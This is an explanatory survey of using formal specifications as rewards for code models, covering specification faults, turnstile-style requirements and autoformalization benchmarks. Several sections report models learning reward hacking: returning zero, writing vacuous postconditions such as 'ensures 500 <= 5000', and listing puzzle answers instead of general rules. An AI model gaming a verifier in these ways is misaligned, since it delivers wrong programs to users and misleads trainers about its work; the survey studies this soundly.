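If a precondition requires an array of two or more elements to be both strictly increasing and strictly decreasing, no input can satisfy it, so every program meets the specification, whatever the postcondition. A program that always returns 7 earns the full reward because its proof is valid, even though the proof covers no inputs.

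*The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports such contradictions among groups of students who used a verifier for the language Eiffel to prove sorting routines correct. Three groups wrote inconsistent specifications, and one group's were beyond repair. Some students had changed conditions without understanding them until the verifier accepted their routines. Verified code that called such a routine would have exposed the problem, because the verifier would have had to prove the impossible precondition at the call. When a model submits only a single function for a reward, there is no caller to expose the problem.

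Contradictory postconditions usually have the opposite effect, since no output can satisfy them and every honest attempt scores zero. But if the verifier does not require termination, a program that loops forever meets even an impossible postcondition. Velvet, the Lean-based verifier that Feng and colleagues use, makes the termination requirement optional. With it turned off, a model could collect the reward for a task that has no solution by writing an infinite loop.

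### The wrong formula, or the wrong request

An author can have the right idea and write a formula that means something else. Suppose a function must reduce a fraction p/q to lowest terms, and its author only rules out results in which both numbers are even:

```
method Reduce(p: int, q: int) returns (x: int, y: int)
  requires p > 0 && q > 0
  ensures x > 0 && y > 0 && x * q == y * p
  ensures x % 2 != 0 || y % 2 != 0
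```

The last line should require x and y to have no common factor above 1, but it only excludes a common factor of 2. A program that halves both numbers as long as both are even meets this specification, yet it reduces 18/30 to 9/15 instead of 3/5. If the author had typed "and" (`&&`) instead of "or" (`||`), the specification would also be too strong. It would still accept 9/15 but would allow no answer for 1/2, so neither the halving program nor a correct one could be proved to meet it.

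A formula can also express one reading of an ambiguous request when the programmer meant another. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One programmer expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. A specification that perfectly captures one reading rewards a program that the second programmer would reject and gives no reward to the program the second programmer wants.

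To select the reading that gives [1, 3, 4], Lahiri offers a postcondition with two parts. Every element of the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. This excludes the other reading, but it also accepts [4, 3, 1, 1], which is out of order and contains a duplicate, because neither part restricts the order of the result or how often a number may occur in it.

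### Behaviour that nobody specified

Some gaps concern whole cases. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) discusses a Dafny specification for finding the first odd number in an array, which returns two values: whether the search succeeded, and a position. The specification described only successful outcomes. If it includes nothing like the following line, the position can be anything when there is no odd number:

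```
  ensures !found ==> index == -1
```

A program could then return 0, and a caller that looks only at the position would mistake the first element for an odd number.

In large projects, a specification may omit whole functions. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, which introduced the benchmark of Python issues mentioned earlier, ask whether the functions in a specification cover all the behaviour that an issue calls for. Suppose an issue reports that a program lists files in the wrong order both on screen and in exported reports. An author writes a flawless specification of the sort for the function that fills the screen:

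```
method FilesForScreen(files: seq<File>) returns (r: seq<File>)
  ensures SortedByName(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(files)
```

A model can fix and verify that function but leave the exported reports unchanged. No clause of the specification is wrong, so a reader who checks it line by line will find nothing to correct.

Preconditions and postconditions cannot express some changes. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues tried to build specifications for 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another set of real issues, all three of their verification tools failed on 22 tasks. Most of these tasks only renamed or moved code. Others changed a function's signature, an internal data structure or a side effect that doesn't appear in any return value. Renaming a function doesn't change its results, so the old code satisfies every specification of those results that the new code satisfies. If a trainer rewarded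 a model for meeting such a specification, the model could earn the reward by leaving the code unchanged. In another task, the fix concerned behavior during a module import, which the researchers had to model by hand.

### Criteria for a good specification

Feng and colleagues define two criteria for a postcondition. Let φ(i, o) mean that the postcondition accepts output o for input i, and let Ô(i) be the set of outputs that the programmer would accept. The postcondition is

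- sound if φ(i, o) holds for every o in Ô(i);
- complete if φ(i, o) fails for every o outside Ô(i).

An unsound postcondition is therefore too strong, and an incomplete one is too weak. Agarwal and colleagues use the terms the other way round. Feng and colleagues do not always follow their own definition. They describe the specifications with invented tie-breaking rules as "still sound", although these specifications reject outputs that the request allows.

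Feng and colleagues also check that each test input satisfies the precondition. Ma, Mikek and colleagues make this a separate criterion, calling a specification admissible if its precondition allows every input that the corrected code should handle. They add two more criteria for code inside a larger project.

A specification can miss what the programmer wanted if it relies on false axioms, which are unproved statements about existing functions that the new code calls. In one issue, the charting library matplotlib cut off parts of histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a reduced set of points. The specification requires the edges to enclose every point as tightly as possible. An axiom states that an existing function, in its "keep all" mode, returns every point in order. If that were false, the proof would still succeed and the plot could still be cut off. A false axiom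 can also prevent the verifier from proving a correct program, for example if it states that a function returns x + 1 when the program relies on the function's real result, x. An axiom must also describe only code that the fix doesn't change, or its author would be assuming part of what the model should prove.

The other criterion is faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification faithful if it matches the request exactly, but Ma, Mikek and colleagues use the word only to mean that the specification covers enough of the task. The file-list specification is sound, complete and admissible for the function it describes, but not faithful.

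The table shows what a failure of each criterion does to a code reward.

| Criterion | Fault when it fails | Can a wrong program earn the reward? | Can a correct program lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Postcondition too strong | No | Yes |
| Complete | Postcondition too weak | Yes | No |
| Admissible | Precondition excludes needed inputs | Yes, if it fails only on those inputs | No |
| Sound axioms | False assumption about other code | Yes | Yes, if it relies on what that code really does |
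| Faithful | Part of the task missing | Yes, if it fails only on that part | No |

Each row shows a single fault, with everything else right. Faults can also combine, so that a specification accepts wrong programs and rejects correct ones, as the fractions specification did with "and".

None of the five criteria excludes a precondition that admits too many inputs. Feng and colleagues treat a broader precondition as a harmless extension, since a program that handles more inputs still handles the ones that matter. Agarwal and colleagues count it as an error. Although a broader precondition cannot make a wrong program pass, it can rule out the program the programmer wanted. In Agarwal and colleagues' search task, for example, if the precondition doesn't require a sorted array, a model can earn the reward only by using a slower method than binary search.

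### A turnstile at the zoo

A specification can also fail because what people want usually lies outside the computer. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished requirements, domain knowledge and specifications in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarizes their definitions. A requirement is what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge is what is true there whatever the software does. A specification describes behaviour that the software can produce directly and that helps satisfy the requirement.

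For a complete example, Zave recommends the pair's earlier paper about a coin-operated turnstile, *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995). The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, and that the software does not keep out visitors who have paid. But the software cannot detect entries. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Three facts about the turnstile connect these signals to the requirement:

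- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- At least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next, mostly because hydraulic damping slows the barrier.

Entries can therefore never exceed pushes, so the software only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins. The specification requires it to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of a push that uses up the last coin, to keep it locked until another coin arrives, and then to unlock it within 250 milliseconds. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as

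E, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the facts about the environment E and the specification S, with no further knowledge of the environment.

A written requirement can be too weak, too strong or too vague. If a zoo requires only that entries never exceed payments, software that never unlocks the entrance barrier satisfies the requirement. Requiring payments and entries to alternate is too strong, because a teacher could no longer pay for a whole class before the children go in. As an example of vagueness, Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, which an airline's programmer has to settle before writing any formula about flights.

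A specification may rely on false assumptions about the environment. Suppose the damping wears out and a visitor can push the barrier only 500 milliseconds after the previous visitor. Software that waits 700 milliseconds before locking meets its specification but lets the second visitor in without paying. Jackson and Zave prefer software that waits, because someone may insert another coin in the meantime and make locking unnecessary.

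Finally, the author may derive the wrong specification from a correct requirement and correct facts. If the deadline is 860 milliseconds instead of 760, a model can earn the reward for software that sometimes locks too late. A deadline of 100 milliseconds would keep out people who have not paid, but software that waits longer than that for another coin would not earn the reward.

An ordinary code reward depends only on whether the program meets S. If someone also writes E and R as formulas, a verifier or proof checker can test whether R follows from E and S. That check would expose the 860-millisecond deadline, but not the worn-out damping or the zoo's failure to mention visitors who have paid.

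For some requirements, no specification that software can meet will capture what the customer wants. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell the software which passenger pressed a button or which one left. Any specification that software can meet with that equipment must therefore describe some other behaviour. A model that implements it perfectly will earn the full reward without giving the customer what they wanted.

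## What do models learn when rewarded for meeting weak specifications?

People wrote or collected the faulty sorting and search specifications as illustrations. Tan instead trained a model on specifications that nobody had weakened on purpose, and the model's reward rose quickly. Tan read some of the verified programs and found that several did not solve the given problem at all.

### Returning zero

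Tan's tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems described in English. Language models had already translated the descriptions into Dafny specifications for the Vericoding benchmark. Each prompt contained the description, the specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 for validation. The seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight programs for each training prompt.

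The reward had three levels:

- 1 if the program compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejected commands that switch off the proof, such as "assume false".

Mean reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps, then fell to 0.539 by step 500. Meanwhile, reward on training tasks rose to 0.752, which Tan takes as a sign of overfitting.

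These figures include partial credit, so they can exceed the share of programs that verified. If a proportion v of programs verify and a further proportion b only compile, the mean reward is v + 0.1b, so a mean of 0.581 implies that between 53.4% and 58.1% of programs verified. Partial credit matters more at low scores. The initial 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of programs verified, or that none did and 22% compiled.

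The training software logged the model's answers to only five validation prompts. Tan read these and found that the verified programs were mostly very short. One task, called Cowbell Packing, had a single postcondition, and the model met it with one line (some names are changed):

```
method Cowbells(n: int, k: int, s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, s)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
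}
```

In another task, Farm-area, the specification used a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it. In simplified form:

```
function Remaining(length: int, width: int): int
{
  length * width - length - width + 1
}

method Farm(length: int, width: int) returns (area: int)
  ensures area == Remaining(length, width)
{
  area := Remaining(length, width);
}
```

Tan counts both as specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. The cowbell program is wrong, and anyone who wanted the problem solved would reject it. The farm program is right if the formula is, so a user would have no reason to complain. It harms only training, because the model gets full reward without practising how to work out an algorithm. Marking the helper as "ghost" in Dafny would let specifications mention it but prevent running code from calling it, though here the model could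 simply copy the one-line formula. With a more complicated definition, the model might have to write a loop and prove that it computes the same value.

Tan checks for cheating by measuring a hack rate, the proportion of verified programs that change a protected clause or use a forbidden command. Neither program counts as a hack, because both leave the specification unchanged and have genuine proofs.

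The thesis doesn't report how much of the reward came from such programs, and five prompts out of 265 are too few to estimate it. Across checkpoints, the logged answers became shorter and more alike, as one would expect if the model was settling on a few templates. The partial credit may have contributed, because it rewards a template that compiles, even one that proves nothing.

### Filtering out the weak tasks

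Tan then tried to remove the exploitable tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks (49%) that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and had at most a little leakage.

The filter kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, the smallest share from any source, compared with 66% for DafnyBench, which has human-written specifications. The first run probably used unusually exploitable data, although the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, and the scores are one model's judgement.

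A new run on the filtered tasks earned much less reward. Reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Reward on the training tasks also fell, so overfitting does not explain the decline.

Tan's explanation for the difficulty is that the training method learns only from groups in which some attempts do better than others. If each attempt verifies with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

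```
1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸
```

A group of attempts is 99% likely to contain both passes and failures when p, the chance that an attempt passes, is one half, but only 15% likely when p is 2%. A model early in training can easily meet a weak postcondition by accident, so exploitable tasks give it many of these mixed groups. Removing those tasks makes the reward more trustworthy but leaves the model with less to learn from.

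The fall in reward does not measure how much of the first run's reward came from exploits, because the filtered tasks also came from eight sources instead of one and excluded the easiest problems, and the model had to answer in a different format.

In a third run, Tan used a model with 30 billion parameters and gave it up to four attempts at each task, with the verifier's error messages provided between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. Since the model and the number of attempts stayed the same, this is good evidence that training improved the system.

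The thesis's abstract instead compares 31.1% with 9.7% from the previous run. That comparison mixes the effects of the larger model, the extra attempts and a new reward. The 9.7% is also a mean reward, not a pass rate. A mean of 0.097 is possible even if no program verified, as long as nearly all of them compiled.

The extra attempts rarely fixed a failed program. In the logged validation episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. More than half of the logged training episodes that began with a failure later produced empty or nearly empty answers.

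### When the model writes the specification

Tan's model could exploit only faults that were already in the specifications, whereas *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) had the model write its own. Given a Dafny program with no annotations, the model had to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. It earned the basic reward if its output compiled and Dafny could prove that output consistent with the program.

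A specification that requires nothing is the easiest to prove. The models learned to leave out clauses that might fail and to add ones that could not:

```
ensures 500 <= 5000
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |rpn| ==> rpn[i].Number? || true
```

The last line seems to require every element of a list to be a number, but "or true" makes it hold for any list.

To discourage this, Yan and colleagues added what they call a subset reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written a reference specification for each program. If the reference has precondition P′ and postcondition Q′, and the model's specification has P and Q, then Dafny must prove two statements:

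```
P′ ⇒ P
P′ ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q′)
```

To earn the reward, the model's specification must cover every input that the reference covers and, for those inputs, reject every output that the reference rejects. Suppose the reference for a function that finds the largest element of an array requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A postcondition that also requires the result to occur in the array earns the reward. The postcondition "ensures true" does not, because it accepts 3 as the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

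The table shows results for the smallest and largest models on 512 held-out programs. All the models first had some supervised training.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Supervised only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| | Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| | Subset reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | Supervised only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
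| | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward alone, the larger model's verification rate rose by 30 percentage points, but the proportion of its specifications that were as strong as the reference rose by only 3. The smaller model reached the same verification rate with far weaker specifications, so the two models would have looked equally good to a trainer who checked only verification. Adding the subset reward lowered the larger model's verification rate by about 7 points and raised its strength score by 18.

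The subset reward also made trivial specifications rare. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a three-billion-parameter model trained with it. Only 4 specifications were trivial, 60 were weaker than the reference, and 51 could not be verified.

One example is a program that finds a princess, marked "p", in a square grid of width n. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains a princess and requires the result to be her position. The model trained on verification alone required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and n − 1, a condition that doesn't involve the princess. The model trained with the subset reward required that the grid contain no princess if both coordinates are −1, and that the coordinates give a square inside the grid that holds a princess if neither is −1.

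Yan and colleagues describe this specification as strictly stronger than the reference because it also covers grids without a princess. The printed version is not strictly stronger, because neither condition applies when exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that always returns (−1, 0) meets the specification on every grid. Dafny should have rejected the second implication for this version, so the version Dafny checked may differ from the printed one.

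With a reward of this kind, the model isn't penalized for omitting something that Claude also left out of the reference. The reward also gives the same score to all specifications that imply the reference, which is one reason Huang and colleagues used a graded reward in SpecRL.

Both of Re:Form's rewards require the specification to agree with the program, even when the program is wrong. Yan and colleagues gave a trained model a faulty absolute-value method that always returns x. The model wrote a specification requiring a non-negative result, and Dafny rejected the program. This is ideal for a programmer, because the specification expressed the intent and exposed the bug. During training, however, that specification would have earned no verification reward, while "the result equals x" would have.

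### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) changed only the gap in the specification and compared the results, using logic puzzles instead of programs. Neither Tan nor Yan and colleagues made this comparison.

Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must find a general rule that explains the directions, written in the notation of the logic programming language Prolog. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. Here is a rule of the kind the puzzle asks for, followed by a shortcut:

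```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

eastbound(train0).
```

Under the rule, a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut only repeats one of the answers given in the puzzle. A check based only on outputs accepts both, because both give the right direction for every train in the puzzle. The check applies its criterion correctly, but the criterion omits the request for a general rule.

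To detect shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, leave properties such as colours unchanged, and test the same answer again. If train0 becomes t1, a rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train0 no longer applies to anything. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one.

Some shortcuts were better disguised. GPT-5 produced this one, shown in abbreviated form:

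```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).
```

The semicolons mean "or". The answer has the form of a rule, but it identifies each train by one of its individual cars. It fails the renaming test because the test also renames the cars.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles. The table covers the 250 hardest, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the answer also passes after renaming.

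| Model | Solved | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 7 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Checking only the outputs would have ranked these models misleadingly. GPT-5 nano would have appeared to solve about 77% of the hardest puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%. Shortcuts were much rarer on easy puzzles, where finding the real rule takes less work. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. Over all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort and more than 80 at high effort, although it also found the real rule for many more puzzles at high effort.

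Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, because no model trained without it took a shortcut. Their comparison of existing models is only suggestive, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models and because two Olmo 3 models trained with such rewards also took no shortcuts. The two larger Olmo models are more closely matched. Helff and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 had the same training setup as Olmo 3 but more reinforcement learning, and that it took 13 shortcuts across all the puzzles while Olmo 3 took none.

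The best evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the check with renamed objects. Both checks scored every answer out of 10 points.

For the copy trained on the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the other copy, the difference stayed close to zero. Only the reward differed between the runs, so the weaker check very probably caused the shortcuts. However, Helff and colleagues did only one run of each kind, with a fairly small model and one type of puzzle.

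Renaming fixes only one omission. A model could still describe each eastbound train by the colours and shapes of all its cars, then join these descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after renaming without expressing any general pattern, and neither score would show this.

### Who controls the specification

The studies differ in who writes the specification and therefore in what a model can exploit. The table includes the experiments by Ma and colleagues, in which an integrity audit prevents changes to the specification.

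| Study | Source of the specification | What a model can exploit | Evidence of intent apart from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Language models, before training | Omissions and leaked answers | Tan's reading of answers to five prompts |
| Yan and colleagues | The model in training | Freedom to require very little | Comparison with Claude's specifications |
| Helff and colleagues | The researchers, with one check for all puzzles | No requirement that the rule be general | The same puzzles with new names |
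| Ma and colleagues | The benchmarks, before training | Omissions | Hidden project tests, for patches only |

Setting the specification in advance prevents a model from writing "ensures true", but it can leave the trainer with no sign that a requirement is missing. When Ma and colleagues trained a model to write only the verified programs for SWE-Proof, without patches, its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. At that rate, every program earns the bonus for a complete proof, so only evidence from outside the specification could show if any of them did not do what their users wanted.

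Tan's evidence is the closest to ordinary use, because nobody designed the cowbell specification to be exploited. It shows that models can learn the exploits that the theory of hackability allows through ordinary training. Yan and colleagues measure how common weak specifications became, but they judge weakness only against another model's specifications. Helff and colleagues can identify the cause only for puzzles about trains.

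As with the weak tests in Zhang's experiment, the damage probably depends on whether one trick works on many tasks. Naming the trains works on every puzzle, and "ensures 500 <= 5000" holds for every program, so training can reinforce a single habit. Tan's tasks are less uniform. A model can return a constant wherever the postcondition is loose enough, but it has to choose one that each specification allows.

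None of these studies measures how much weak specifications harm a model that writes verified programs. Tan discarded the suspect tasks instead of repairing them, so the later runs used different problems. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the original specifications and one with repaired ones, then judge both by tests that neither had seen.

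## How well do language models turn requests into specifications?

Language models wrote the specifications that Tan's model learned to exploit. Newer models write much better specifications, but the size of the improvement depends on the scoring method. Published success rates on nearly the same set of short programming problems range from under 2% to almost 99%.

### From a sentence to a formula

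Autoformalization, the translation of a request into a specification, takes four steps. Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, describe a system that repeats them for each part of a specification, and they illustrate it with a problem from APPS. A depot is a grid of n rows and m columns, and some of its cells contain walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and its column. The program must determine whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to place it. The model has to:

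1. Read the request, including what it only implies. In the problem's example the depot has a single cell and the bomb goes at (1, 1), so rows and columns count from 1.
2. Choose types and functions. The grid can be a list of strings, and the answer a truth value with two whole numbers. Two helper functions are useful: ValidPos, for whether a position lies in the grid, and WipesAll, for whether a bomb there destroys every wall.
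3. Write the conditions.
4. Compile the result, and correct it if the compiler reports an error.

In Dafny's notation, the main condition is roughly:

```
if possible then
  ValidPos(x, y, n, m) && WipesAll(x, y, n, m, cell)
else
  forall r, c :: ValidPos(r, c, n, m) ==> !WipesAll(r, c, n, m, cell)
```

Expecto has the model write this first, with only an English description of each helper, and then define the helpers one at a time.

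Compiling catches misspelled names and mismatched types, but a specification can compile and still mean the wrong thing. Lee and Heo also tried an older prompt on this problem, from a study by Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* The prompt asks for a simple postcondition, and the model wrote:

```
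assert (not possible) or (1 <= y <= n and 1 <= x <= m)
```

This assertion is valid Python, but it is both too weak and too strong, and no compiler would report either fault. A program that always answers "impossible" passes it, and so does one that always places the bomb at (1, 1). The assertion also rejects some correct answers because it confuses rows with columns; x is the row and should be at most n. In a depot with two rows and one column, a bomb at (2, 1) destroys every wall, yet the assertion rejects that answer.

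Expecto therefore also checks each part against examples. Suppose the model defines ValidPos as if rows and columns counted from 0. The only valid position in the one-cell depot would be (0, 0), so the specification would reject the example's answer of (1, 1) however the model defined WipesAll. A solver can detect this before the model defines WipesAll, and Expecto then prompts the model to try again. But the check can miss errors that the examples don't expose. A one-cell depot is square, so it would not reveal that the model had swapped rows and columns.

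### Early measurements

In 2023 Endres and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, to write postconditions for the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark. They used an expanded test set that averaged 775 tests per problem.

They called a postcondition correct if the reference program satisfied it on every test input. By that definition the postcondition "true" is always correct, so they also measured what share of faulty programs each correct postcondition caught. To collect faulty programs, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 ordinary solutions and 200 deliberately wrong ones for each problem, then kept the ones that failed the tests in different ways, a median of 55 per problem.

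The table shows GPT-4's results with two prompts. It wrote ten postconditions per problem with each.

| What the prompt asked for | Correct postconditions | Problems with at least one correct | Faulty programs caught, on average | Problems where one postcondition caught them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full behaviour | 63% | 88% | 85% | 62% |
| One aspect of the behaviour | 77% | 96% | 52% | 26% |

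When models were asked for less, their postconditions were correct more often but caught fewer faults. Endres and colleagues also sorted 900 postconditions by hand. Almost half included a check of the result's type, and these caught only 27% of faulty programs on average. Less than a fifth equated part of the result with a formula, and these caught 89%.

### Different prompts, different errors

Lee and Heo ran Expecto with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. They counted a specification as right if it accepted every correct input-output pair and rejected more than half of the wrong ones, which they made by shuffling the correct outputs among the inputs. For Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, a specification had to accept all the passing tests and catch the bug. The table also gives results for the two older prompts on APPS.

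| Method and benchmark | Right | Too weak | Too strong | Both, or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecto, HumanEval (164 problems) | 103 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| Expecto, APPS (127 problems) | 59 | 51 | 11 | 6 |
| Full-behaviour prompt, APPS | 24 | 17 | 61 | 25 |
| One-aspect prompt, APPS | 21 | 62 | 26 | 18 |
| Expecto, Defects4J (501 methods) | 42 | 401 | 24 | 34 |

Expecto got more than twice as many APPS specifications right as either older prompt. Part of its advantage came from checking its drafts against three correct examples per problem. Without those examples, it got 40 specifications right, still well ahead of both older prompts.

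Expecto starts from a permissive specification and adds restrictions, so most of its failures are too weak. The full-behaviour prompt more often produced specifications that were too strong, because the model added constraints that correct outputs violated. Expecto's failures are more troublesome for someone training a model, because a specification that is too weak can accept incorrect programs.

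The low score on Defects4J, about 8%, may partly reflect the requests, which were comments from the source code. A comment that omits the behaviour at fault gives a model little to formalize. One comment that did include the necessary detail described a method for counting the ways to choose k things from n, and warned that results may be too large for the available bits when n exceeds 66. Expecto included that limit in its specification, which caught an overflow bug. The specification from the one-aspect prompt only required the result to be at least 1.

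### Proving that two specifications agree

VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 tasks, tests whether models can write specifications in Lean. Ye and colleagues compared each specification with a reference, by proof where possible and otherwise by tests. The tests include wrong outputs, such as [1, 2, 4] for removing the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3, the best model at launch, got 52.3% of the specifications right, meaning they were neither too weak nor too strong.

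*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for 161 HumanEval problems. The model must prove in Lean that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. At launch, 71% to 87% of specifications compiled, depending on the model and method, but no model proved more than three of the 161 (1.9%) equivalent to the reference within the ten-minute limit.

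In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three newer coding agents and longer time limits. Every specification the agents wrote compiled. A fresh session of the same agent then tried to prove each specification equivalent to the reference. If it could not, it judged whether the specification was still a valid reading of the request. The table counts a problem as a success if at least one of an agent's two or three runs succeeded.

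| Agent and model | Judged valid | Proved equivalent | Proved equivalent, where the reference was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 of 161 | 67 of 161 | 65 of 80 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 150 of 161 | 60 of 161 | 58 of 80 |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 140 of 161 | 46 of 161 | 44 of 80 |

The gap between the first two columns is large because half of the references were wrong. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of them, plus one in a helper function, and Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding. The first column is less well supported, because each agent judged specifications written by its own model, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work.

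### How careful people got half of them wrong

Thakur and colleagues had not been careless. Each reference took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 for a second person to review. They also tried to avoid specifications that reveal how to write the program. One problem asks whether a list q is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. The obvious specification makes the result true exactly when both conditions hold, but a model can copy that straight into its program. Their paper presents this as a better version, here slightly simplified:

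```
(result → Palindrome q) ∧
(result → sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The last two lines restate the first two, so this specification is another one-way implication. Sosso and colleagues point out that a program that always returns false satisfies it. The version that Thakur and colleagues rejected for revealing too much did not have this flaw.

In 48 of the 80 faulty references, people had expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common fault, in 15 references, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, the specification for a calculation modulo p required p to be positive as part of the result's correctness. No output is acceptable when p is 0, so no program can meet the specification. Another 12 references lacked parentheses, which changed how Lean grouped the conditions. Other faults had nothing to do with Lean. One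 reference described decrypting a message instead of encrypting it, and another selected the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

Claude made few notation mistakes. Most of its faulty specifications described the task incorrectly or left out a requirement. A short set of guidelines on things like edge cases reduced faulty specifications from 10 to 2 per run.

Claude still wrote a program and proved that it met the reference specification for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems whose faults made the specification weaker, compared with 21 of the other 64. A reward for checked proofs would have counted all 34 programs as successes. Where the reference was merely too weak, some of the programs may still do what was requested.

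### Two valid readings

For another 13 problems, the reference was sound, but Claude never matched it because the request was ambiguous. For example, in two tasks that select items from a list, Claude's specifications required the selected items to stay in their original order, while the references allowed any order.

Sosso and colleagues tried to solve this by asking Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems whose reference specification it had not matched in the run with guidelines. Claude wrote 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 of the 105 problems, were provably equivalent to the reference.

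A literal reading can also make a task impossible. In one problem, the program must find a zero of a polynomial and return it as a fraction. All the specifications the agents wrote required an exact zero. But x³ + 2, for example, has no zero that is a fraction, so no program can meet them. The reference allows a small error, which neither the request nor its examples mention.

### Faults in other published specifications

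Like CLEVER, FVAPPS has faulty specifications. Thakur and colleagues criticize this benchmark, a collection of 4,715 programming problems with model-written specifications in Lean. One problem asks for the minimum cost of winning every vote in an election where some voters must be paid and others vote the way the crowd does. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the specification, which requires the cost to be at least zero, no more than the sum of all the voters' prices, and zero in some easy cases.

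In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) used automated tools to search for such faults in five benchmarks of mathematical theorems in Lean. The tools produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. These numbers do not give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions, one problem can produce several findings, and many findings are only warnings, for example about a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero.

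The tools proved 398 of the findings to be real faults, such as false theorems or contradictory assumptions. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Such axioms could let a model cite a statement instead of proving it. The proven faults exclude most mistranslations, because proof alone cannot detect them.

Lean's rules for arithmetic caused many of the warnings. In one problem, the set M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and the set N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, so M is a proper subset of N. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, for which 1 − 4 equals 0. When b is 1, 2 or 3, the formula for N therefore gives 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. N no longer contains 2, which is still in M, so the statement that M is a proper subset of N becomes false. Four of CLEVER's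 faulty references went wrong in a similar way, through subtraction or division of natural numbers.

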